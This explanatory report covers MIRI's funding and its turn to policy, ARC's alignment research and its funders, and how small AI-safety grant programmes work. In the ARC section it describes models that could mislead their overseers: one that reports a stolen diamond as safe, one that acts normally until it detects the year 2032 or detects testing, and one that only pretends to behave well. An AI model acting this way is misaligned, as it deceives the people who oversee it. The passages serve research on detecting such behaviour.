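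About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy ended that partnership after Delo faced legal charges. It explained in an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019) that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid the whole amount.

Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research therefore helped determine how many researchers MIRI could employ, as did large gifts from cryptocurrency investors, which began in 2017. With money from both sources, MIRI increased its spending from $1.65 million in 2015 to more than $7.4 million in 2020. It expected to have 20 researchers by February 2020.

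### Private research and its failure

Much of this growth went into a programme that MIRI began in 2017. Its researchers looked for a way to build AI whose workings people could understand, as an alternative to the usual method of training. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them.

Soares's main worry was that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Some mathematical ideas, such as interval arithmetic, carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic is used to calculate how large a rounding error could be, and it doesn't make computers faster. But probability theory helped researchers invent modern image-recognition software, and MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of idea it would find. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, and Soares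 saw little benefit in explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders.

Soares expected that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback, and struggle to show donors what their money had paid for. He wrote that MIRI could now accept these substantial drawbacks partly because it was less short of funds than before.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, and both thought it was moving too slowly compared with AI in general. Soares did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Because the work was secret, outsiders were even less able to tell. MIRI published some other research in that period, including Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on how to reason when the true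 hypothesis may not be among those considered.

### Public warning and policy

MIRI began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and moved into communications and policy in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, gave two reasons for the change. He thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction. Policymakers had also become much more willing to discuss that risk since the release of ChatGPT, which made an international agreement seem more achievable. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI put public communication and policy change at the top of its priorities. MIRI said the aim of its communications work was a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development.

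The communications team's largest project so far is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. The team also arranges interviews and writes for newspapers. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that covers jobs, privacy and other subjects as well as extinction. MIRI hopes this range will reach people who don't yet worry about extinction.

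MIRI's technical governance team studies how a halt could work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in AI but still let people use existing, safe applications. Countries would need to detect cheating, so the team also works on compute verification, or checking how others use their AI chips. It published a guide to the subject on the *MIRI TGT Blog* in September 2026. The team had six papers accepted at a workshop of a major machine learning conference in 2026. That October, MIRI updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI.

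### Supporters and critics

Many readers of Bourgon's post welcomed the change. One argued that if researchers can't speed up alignment, they can only slow down the rest of AI, and another admired MIRI's humility in setting aside its life's work. A critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from technical research. Funding for technical work has grown steeply since then, so any such discouragement has been small compared with other influences.

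MIRI's most divisive decision was to part with its Agent Foundations team (MIRI 2024). Critics pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful mainly if someone uses the extra time to solve the alignment problem. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership had too little hope in the team's research to keep funding it, though the employee personally thought it did more good than harm. Others thought the researchers would be better off away from MIRI's politics, since funders who disagreed with a halt might still support mathematics. That support was hard to find, and an organisation set up to help several of the researchers got only fairly small sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

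Other critics doubt the message itself. In the EA Forum discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one of them quoted Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier wrote that Yudkowsky's early warnings were about hand-coded programs, and that the authors had reached the same conclusions about neural networks, which work quite differently. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the argument had never depended on the type of program. Sabien argued that any system powerful enough to do what people most want would be very hard to make safe, and that neural networks are even harder because nobody designs their inner workings.

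That explains why the conclusion stayed the same, but it doesn't prove the book's much stronger claim that everyone would die. As another participant noted, people can imagine unsafe AI that doesn't kill everyone, and ruling out those cases requires arguments about how real systems behave.

Would-be donors also asked for a list of past projects with their costs and results. Sabien said that MIRI suits donors who will pay for varied experiments, most of which fail, and that those who want a specific product should give less. Sabien counted the early agent foundations work and the book as clear successes, and the failed research push as a good bet that produced essentially nothing. There is little evidence so far of the new strategy's influence, and most of it comes from MIRI, which reports that several members of Congress found the book valuable.

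### Where the money comes from now

In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year. It actually spent $7.66 million, according to its *Financial Statements*, which outside auditors approved in July 2026.

| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25M | $1.76M |
| Outreach | $1.76M | $3.80M |
| Management and general | $1.45M | $2.01M |
| Fundraising | $0.02M | $0.09M |
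| Total | $6.48M | $7.66M |

MIRI's spending on research fell by almost half, while its spending on outreach more than doubled. Advertising alone rose from $250 to $350,309. MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so it spent less than the $1.76 million research total on technical alignment.

MIRI's income for 2025 was $4.58 million, about $3.1 million less than it spent. Investments brought in $1.79 million of that, more than the $1.47 million in contributions. Book sales and royalties added $378,000, which MIRI says did not cover the cost of producing and promoting the book. MIRI ended the year with net assets of $12.4 million.

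MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, had a target of $6 million, enough to bring its reserves to two years of spending. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. SFF added $1.6 million, which it had promised only if other donors matched it, for a total of $3.4 million. At least $1.1 million of this is not in the 2025 accounts, which show only $2.3 million in contributions and grants combined.

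The number of people who give small amounts to MIRI has hardly changed in seven years, despite a bestselling book. MIRI's 2018 appeal raised $946,981 from 345 people. The average gift has roughly doubled since then, but together the gifts pay for only a few months of MIRI's work.

In early 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the $6 million target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz's gift was about 61% of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised from the appeal and these two gifts. His fortune had also funded Open Philanthropy's grants, so MIRI again depends heavily on the donor who was its largest supporter in 2020.

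Cryptocurrency is the other main source of large gifts. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists 12 donors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000. Five made their money in cryptocurrency or are known for creating it: three anonymous investors in Ethereum, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and Jed McCaleb, who developed the currencies Ripple and Stellar. One of the anonymous investors gave in 2026 and may be the source of the $2.9 million. Cryptocurrency donors have usually given MIRI more when prices were high, and MIRI thinks falling prices in late 2025 may have reduced what its appeal raised.

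## What does the Alignment Research Center do, and who funds it?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on the mathematical theory of alignment, an approach that MIRI has largely given up. Paul Christiano founded ARC in Berkeley in 2021. He had previously run OpenAI's team for aligning language models and was one of the advisers who read MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ARC had a reputation for unusually abstract work, even among AI safety groups. Its researchers come from fields such as set theory, statistical physics and computational complexity, according to *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page for applicants to the MATS research training programme.

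ARC's evaluations team, ARC Evals, became a separate nonprofit in 2023 and is now called METR, according to the EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. The team had shared an organisation with ARC's theorists mostly for convenience, so METR's later success is not much evidence for or against ARC's theoretical work.

Christiano left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. He returned as executive director in 2026 and still spends one day a week at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

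### The diamond and the camera

ARC's first technical report, in December 2021, introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK): how to train a model to report information it holds internally, even when people can't check the answer.

The report's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls the vault's machinery and can predict what a camera will show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted video and choose actions that leave the diamond in place.

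Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video looks the same as it would if the diamond were safe. But to predict that video correctly, the model may have had to compute what the thief did. If so, the model contains the information that the diamond is gone, though the video doesn't show it.

An obvious remedy is to train the model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", but this may not teach it to report what it knows. People supply the answer in many cases where they are sure of it, and training rewards the model for matching them. A model could earn a perfect score either by reporting what it knows about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answer in every case that people understand, but when the thief holds up the photograph, the model that learned to predict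 people's beliefs answers that the diamond is safe.

More examples of the same kind don't help, because people's labels record what people believe. Favouring the simplest model that gives the right answers isn't enough either. If the model represents the vault in very complicated terms, translating that representation into human language could be harder than imitating a person.

ARC's researchers reject a method before building anything if they can tell any plausible story in which it eventually fails, as they explain in *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*. This lets them consider many ideas quickly, but they acknowledge that they may miss methods that would work on real models.

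In early 2022 ARC held a contest for new ideas. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. The largest prize was $20,000. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, was among the winners. ARC would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

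By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, equal to about a fifth of ARC's 2022 spending. The contest produced promising ideas but no solution, and ARC turned to a mathematical question it considered central to ELK: how to make good estimates by assuming things are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

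### How to estimate a rare failure

ARC's current programme grew out of that question. Developers usually measure how often a model fails by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and counting the failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a dangerous model that sampling would miss because it behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

ARC plans to use the model's internal workings to calculate the risk. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by the ARC physicist Mike Winer, describes an algorithm that would record the structure that appears in a model during training. A second algorithm would use this record to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe on a given range of inputs. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. The record, which ARC calls an explanation, could be as long as the model itself, and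 people would not have to be able to understand it.

To see why structure helps, suppose a chatbot does harm only if it writes a dangerous answer and a filter misses it. Each happens on 1 prompt in 1,000. If they are independent, meaning neither changes the chance of the other, the chance of both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose a researcher discovers that both problems are much more common in one rare language, which makes up 1% of prompts. In that language, the chatbot writes a dangerous answer 5% of the time, and the filter misses 5% of the time. If the two problems are independent within the language, both happen on 0.25% of its prompts, or 25 out of every million prompts overall. All the other languages together add only about 0.25 per million, so the estimate rises from 1 to about 25 per million.

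In general, for any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B).

The last term, the covariance, corrects for events that occur together more or less often than they would if they were independent. Here it is about 24 per million.

A tester would need roughly 4 million prompts to measure the same rate within about 10% by sampling. That many would produce about 100 harmful cases, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. A tester who knew about the rare language could get similar precision from about 4,000 prompts in it, which is enough to measure both 5% rates. The reduction in prompts grows as failures become rarer. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Knowing this structure reduces the samples needed from about 10^18 to about 3 million.

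The danger is missing the correlation. The first estimate in the chatbot example was 25 times too low, and nothing in the multiplication would have revealed the mistake.

ARC hopes to eventually calculate even the 5% rates from the network, without sampling. It calls estimates "mechanistic" if they come from reasoning about how the network works. If a hundred sampled answers are good, a sampling method treats the untested answers as probably good too. A mechanistic method can't do this unless the network's structure gives a reason to, since a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

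Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods by whether they can compete with sampling. With enough computing power to run a network N times, sampling has an average squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is a mechanistic method at least as accurate for the same amount of computing, given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network. In a more practical version of the conjecture, finding the explanation must also take no longer than roughly the time it took to train the network. Developers would then pay about twice as much for a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

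The conjecture isn't fully precise, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

### Results in 2025 and 2026

ARC started with problems that have no hidden structure. In 2025 its researchers developed mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several of these problems, such as estimating how often a random answer satisfies a randomly generated logical formula. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a family of such methods.

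Their main result concerns neural networks with random weights, like those of a network before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied a simple type of network in which each unit adds up weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. They wanted to estimate the network's average output over random inputs.

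Their algorithm never runs the network on an input. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. If a unit's total follows a standard bell curve, for instance, replacing the negative values with zero gives an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. When the next layer adds two outputs X and Y, the variance of the sum is

Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

Dropping the covariance would mean treating X and Y as independent, so this is the same correction as in the chatbot example. More detailed versions of the algorithm also track relationships among three or four units at a time, which is more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

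The researchers proved that for any fixed number of layers, their method is faster than sampling once the layers are wide enough. To reach a small squared error ε² in a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and their method n/ε². The proof covers networks whose units apply polynomials, but not the replace-with-zero rule used in the experiments, though the researchers believe they could extend it to that rule.

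In experiments on networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no such event.

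Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the method loses accuracy because training makes the weights less random. This is a serious limitation for a plan that depends on understanding trained models.

ARC's work on trained networks shows how hard that step is. *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Researchers explained one with 10 parameters (adjustable numbers) well enough to calculate its error rate, about 1 in 13,000, in a handful of operations. They more or less understand another with 32 parameters, but have not explained one with 432. They found units in it that track the largest number so far, but most of its other units have too many connections to analyse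 in the same way. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network, which is billions of times smaller than the largest language models.

In 2026 ARC opened another contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better ways to estimate the output of random networks. The networks have eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own methods had run into trouble. A computer scores the entries, and contestants may use AI without limit. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says it wants to learn how much AI can contribute now that a score can measure progress on some of its central problems. Christiano has also been looking to hire someone to automate as much of ARC's research as possible.

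Other parts of the plan have received little attention. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, and even less on defining the good behaviour that developers would train for. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but Winer can't say how that would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

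### Christiano's bets and the objections

Christiano presents ARC as a backup in case existing safety methods stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he thinks has a 20–30% chance of happening. People might then have only months or years to find an alternative, and he thinks it would help to have done some of the work in advance.

He says ARC's plan relies mainly on two bets. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one in the end. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it, so a computer able to train a network could also find an explanation for the network's behaviour. He considers this second bet much riskier and gives it less than even odds.

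Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. These are guesses by the person who designed the plan, and they are modest enough that he could be right even if ARC fails. The 6-to-12-month estimate is therefore more useful to outsiders than the 10%.

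David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left with serious doubts. His biggest worry concerns facts that a network absorbs from its training data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people's writing does, and nothing inside the network explains how Obama became president. An explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But it might then also include "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as a brute fact, and so fail to reveal that the model is only pretending.

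Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent. It accepts facts without explanation only when they are about the outside world, and it prefers simple ones, such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama". A model's good behaviour in every situation is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC's method should look for simpler facts that account for it.

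That answers the objection in principle, but ARC has not yet shown that the method can separate the two kinds of fact in a real model. Hilton had earlier conceded that ARC can't avoid the problem, because any model with realistic alignment problems will have learned from real data. Christiano thinks the problem can wait until ARC is able to explain networks in purely computational settings.

Matolcsi also doubted that a search for explanations would examine the relevant parts of a network. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deep explanations might use up its computing time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that plans a deception. Christiano replies that ARC no longer needs to choose what to explain, because the explanation describes all the structure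 that training put into the network and the estimator handles the remaining details by computing for longer.

This is clearer than the earlier plan and, as Christiano acknowledges, more ambitious. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but felt too far removed from ARC's work to assess it.

Another objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can, in any practical amount of time, learn more from its code than from running it. If a harmful plan could be hidden this well in a network's weights, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch the whole of training, when the structure first appears. But Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and would regard continued failure to find one as a major warning sign.

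Matolcsi still saw some value in the work, because the researchers might find a useful technique even if the full plan fails. In that case, Matolcsi thought outsiders should judge ARC by the same standard as other groups that study the inner workings of neural networks.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy has given ARC far less than it gave CHAI or MIRI. Its first grant was $265,000 for general support in March 2022. It added $1.25 million over two years that November, also for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022). Open Philanthropy lists no other grants to ARC. The two grants total about $1.5 million, roughly a tenth of what MIRI received, although the funder's public lists have omitted some grants to other groups.

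ARC also received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, ARC said it would return the money because it morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Open Philanthropy's second grant was for the same amount in the same month, so it may have been a replacement, but neither organisation's grant description gives that reason.

In 2022 ARC had eight employees, revenue of $4.5 million and expenses of $1.4 million, according to tax data compiled by Intellispect. Even if that revenue included all the money from Open Philanthropy and FTX, other sources must have supplied about $1.7 million.

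ARC's later accounts are harder to interpret because of the split with METR. Kindora, another site that compiles data on nonprofits, lists a 2025 payment of $4,553,935 from ARC to METR for the spin-off, but other compilers date it to 2024. If the 2024 date is correct, ARC's own work cost about $4.5 million that year. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR spent $8.2 million and took in $13.6 million in 2024, so the former evaluations team was probably already larger than ARC.

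Governments now pay for some of ARC's research. The UK's Alignment Project helped fund the 2026 paper on random networks, and Wilson Wu, one of its lead researchers, had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the UK fund, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Some of OpenAI's money may therefore have reached ARC, but the published figures don't show which projects each funder's money supported.

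ARC needs donors and public grants because it has nothing to sell. It publishes its theorems and code, so companies can use them without paying, and if it succeeds, the main benefit would be lower risk for everyone. METR, by contrast, provides tests that AI companies want, though it limits what it accepts from them. ARC's methods could become commercially useful if they made it cheaper to train models to avoid rare failures, as Wu and colleagues hope. For now, they work best on small, untrained networks that no company would sell. A company that wanted this kind of research could also hire the researchers and keep the results. Christiano and Hilton both used to work at OpenAI.

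General support suits ARC because its plans change quickly. In his replies to Matolcsi, Christiano rejected positions that ARC had held only a year earlier. Donors who give such freedom usually have little evidence for judging the research, as Open Philanthropy found with MIRI. ARC has made its work easier to judge by choosing a goal that outsiders can check. A donor who can't follow the mathematics can still ask whether ARC's methods beat sampling, and whether they do so yet on the 432-parameter network.

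## How are small grants decided and paid?

Small grants are awards of up to about $300,000, usually to one person or project for a year or less. In some programmes one person can approve a grant within days, while in others a dozen evaluators compare hundreds of applications over several months. The table shows how the main programmes worked in autumn 2026, based mostly on figures that Manifund compiled.

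| Programme | Who decides | Time to a decision | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round | 12 evaluators and two donors | About 5 months from the deadline | 115 grants from about 200 finalists |
| SFF speculation grants | Any one of about 40 people | A week at the fastest, with no upper limit | Not published |
| Manifund | Individual regrantors and donors | Often days | Not published |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | BlueDot's staff | 5 days on average | Not published |
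| grantmaking.ai | Reviewers, with $1 million from one donor | Not published | 33 of 581 |
| Transformative AI Fund | A full-time fund manager | 6–8 weeks, longer at first | Not published |
| Lightcone Commons | 15 evaluators and several donors | About 2 months from the deadline | Not published |

Few applicants succeed at the funders that publish how many people applied. The grantmaking.ai round funded 5.7% of its applicants. ACX Grants, a general programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funded 42 of 654, or 6.4%, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). SFF's rate looks much higher because it counts only applications that had passed a first screening.

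### SFF's S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away most of its money through the S-Process, short for "simulation process". Its evaluators estimate how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more, rather than voting on applications or proposing a sum for each one. For instance, a researcher's first $40,000 might let her work full-time for six months, while the next $40,000 might pay for an assistant she could manage without.

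Software then has the evaluators take turns. On each turn, it allocates a small sum to the applicant that the evaluator values most, after accounting for what everyone has given so far.

Suppose Ana and Ben are evaluators with $40,000 each, which the software hands out in steps of $10,000. The applicants are a theory project, a benchmark for testing AI models, and a training course. Ana and Ben value each further $10,000 as follows:

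| | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the theory project | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana on the benchmark | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana on the course | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the theory project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the benchmark | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben on the course | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Ana goes first, and each of them has four turns:

1. Ana gives to the theory project (10). Ben gives to the benchmark (9).
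2. Ana gives to the theory project again (8). Ben gives to the course (8), because a second $10,000 for the benchmark is worth only 6 to him.
3. Ana stays with the theory project (6). Ben returns to the benchmark (6).
4. Ana gives to the theory project (4), and Ben to the course (5).

The theory project ends up with $40,000, even though Ben would have given it nothing, and the benchmark and the course get $20,000 each. If Ana had been the only evaluator, she would have given $10,000 to the benchmark, since its first $10,000 is worth 7 to her. But Ben had already paid for that part, so her money was worth more to her in the theory project, which only she liked.

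A committee that averaged the two sets of values would have given $30,000 each to the benchmark and the theory project, and $20,000 to the course. SFF allocates some of its money this way, through an imaginary evaluator whose values are the average of the real evaluators' values. That evaluator accounted for $10.4 million of the $63 million SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. The donors use similar curves to decide how much money each real evaluator controls, and they can adjust the grants at the end.

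A few enthusiastic evaluators can account for most of a recommended grant. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI. Three evaluators on its Freedom Track, which looks for work that protects people's freedom, accounted for $1.56 million of this, and the six on its Main Track accounted for $46,000. Two of those six were MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, so conflicts of interest may explain part of the difference.

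The method depends on evaluators having time to form good opinions. In 2026 they had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 the year before, and SFF told them to expect 30 hours of work. That averages nine minutes per proposal, although they had to evaluate only 50 properly. One evaluator wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that they had probably read no application in full because the applications were so long, and that colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Another evaluator's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million.

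Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with these criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Mowshowitz had been an SFF evaluator four times, sometimes working several times the expected 30 hours, and still felt short of time. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, replied that a shorter form would attract more careless applications and that evaluators could divide the proposals among themselves. Even the first critic guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money.

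### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a full round takes six to eight months, so it also lets about 40 people make faster awards called speculation grants. Each "speculator" has a budget, typically $400,000, and can approve a grant alone. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

A speculation grant is an advance on the main round. If SFF's evaluators later recommend a larger total for the project, it receives the difference. A researcher who received $30,000 early gets another $20,000 if the evaluators recommend a total of $50,000. If they recommend only $10,000, she gets nothing more but keeps the $30,000. In 2025, speculators awarded the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $235,000, while the evaluators recommended $85,000.

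The evaluators' opinion also changes the speculator's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and spends $50,000 of it on one grant. The evaluators later judge that this grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best project. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for these grants, has chosen to multiply such values by three, so Alice gets back $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000.

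This gives more money to speculators whose choices the evaluators think are good. But the evaluators often judge a grant before the research has produced results, so speculators do best by predicting what the evaluators will like, which may differ from what turns out to work.

Speculation grants also serve as the first screening. An applicant needs one to be sure of a place in the main round, though an evaluator can occasionally add a project without one. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. SFF doesn't publish how many applicants the speculators turn down, so the 95% figure can't be read as a success rate.

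### Regranting and rapid grants

On Manifund, applicants post their proposals publicly, and anyone can donate to them. Each of its regrantors can fund a proposal without a committee's approval. With only about two full-time staff, Manifund funded about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, at an average of about $42,000 each.

One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads Manifund's Falcon Fund. It offers $500,000, mostly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and aims to decide in about a week. By late September it had given $140,000 to five projects.

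BlueDot Impact makes smaller grants in much larger numbers. Its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000 for projects, events or travel. The application takes about 15 minutes, and applicants wait five days on average for an answer. People who want to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity can apply for up to $200,000. That application takes 45 minutes, and the average wait is 12 days. BlueDot also offers larger seed grants to new projects and decides on them in about four weeks.

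By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, not counting the seed grants. The average was about $7,200. All but 27 dated from 2026, a rate of about four a day that year.

The grantmaking.ai round, which Manifund hosted, had a fixed budget of $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. It funded 33 grants averaging $30,303. Of the 581 applications, the organisers screened out 143 and reviewers endorsed 91. If all 33 funded projects had a reviewer's endorsement, another 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, or about 0.1% of the $1.85 billion that the main funders expected to give in 2026. The round closed in July, and the organisers have not announced another.

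### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a well-known place for individuals to seek money for a first project. EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that ran it, reports more than 820 LTFF grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025.

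The LTFF's managers closed it in August 2026, and its departing head explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Other funders had begun to make many of the same kinds of grants, and the managers, most of whom worked on the fund part-time, had other projects they considered more useful. The head also found it increasingly hard to make unusual grants within the Centre. Grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics could create legal or reputational risks and took disproportionate time, so the head had started to limit which grants to consider.

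The departing head also thought that full-time grantmakers tend to lose touch with the work they fund. LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. EA Funds instead hired Lowe Lundin to run LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, full-time. It believes that dedicated staff can answer applicants faster, and that slow answers push people into doctorates or safer jobs. LTFF's drop to 20 grants suggests EA Funds is right about speed, but doesn't show which kind of grantmaker chooses better projects.

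The new fund accepts applications at any time and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. LTFF gave it about $0.9 million to start with and set aside another $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects. By November, the new fund had not published any grants.

### What Lightcone Commons changes

Most of LTFF's remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, a shared platform for donors that Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026. Habryka was one of LTFF's managers and helped design SFF's speculation grants. The platform uses the S-Process but drops some of the rules that SFF's evaluators had complained about.

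Habryka (2026) explained in *Lightcone Commons* that applicants have to complete only four sections: what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some logistical details. They don't need a speculation grant first. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise and don't have to attend meetings.

Donors can follow an evaluator's advice, choose projects themselves, or do both. If two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while the other has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first donor pays about $67,000 and the second about $33,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Neither donor can veto a project the other wants to fund.

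Donors must pay within two months of the final decision, or Habryka will bar them from future rounds. They can also give trusted people budgets for immediate grants, which are repaid from the next round if the funded project does well in it. Habryka hopes to eventually run a round every month and answer most applicants within two to three weeks.

The platform charges donors a fee of 5% on top of their grants. The evaluators whose advice the donors follow receive part of this fee, equal to 2% of the grants, so an evaluator who directs $5 million would earn $100,000. The fee pays for careful work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend spending money when waiting might be better. Lightcone waived its fees on LTFF's money because Habryka was involved in both. One reader of LTFF's announcement replied that a greater risk was bias in who gets the grants, since many applicants would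 be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing.

The first round was more popular with donors than Habryka had expected. By November the platform expected the round to give about $45 million, roughly twice the original estimate. Applicants were supposed to hear by about 23 October. Lightcone Commons had not published a list of grants by 1 November, but at least one recipient, the forecasting site Manifold Markets, had announced a grant of $275,000.

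### From approval to payment

A recommendation doesn't guarantee payment, and SFF withdrew one in October 2026 three days after announcing it. Of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025, $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money from other donors.

Tax status causes other delays. A US charity can easily give money to another charity, but it has to establish that an individual's work counts as charitable before paying them. SFF avoids this by requiring independent researchers to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. One sponsor, Ashgro, was due to receive all or part of eight of SFF's 2025 grant recommendations. Lightcone Commons accepts individuals without a sponsor and provides one if their work qualifies.

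A researcher at a university doesn't need a sponsor, but the university may take part of the grant for overhead. A $40,000 grant leaves $36,000 for the research if the university keeps 10%, and $28,000 if it keeps 30%. A funder can limit overhead, as the Foresight Institute does, but a university might then refuse a grant that doesn't cover its costs.

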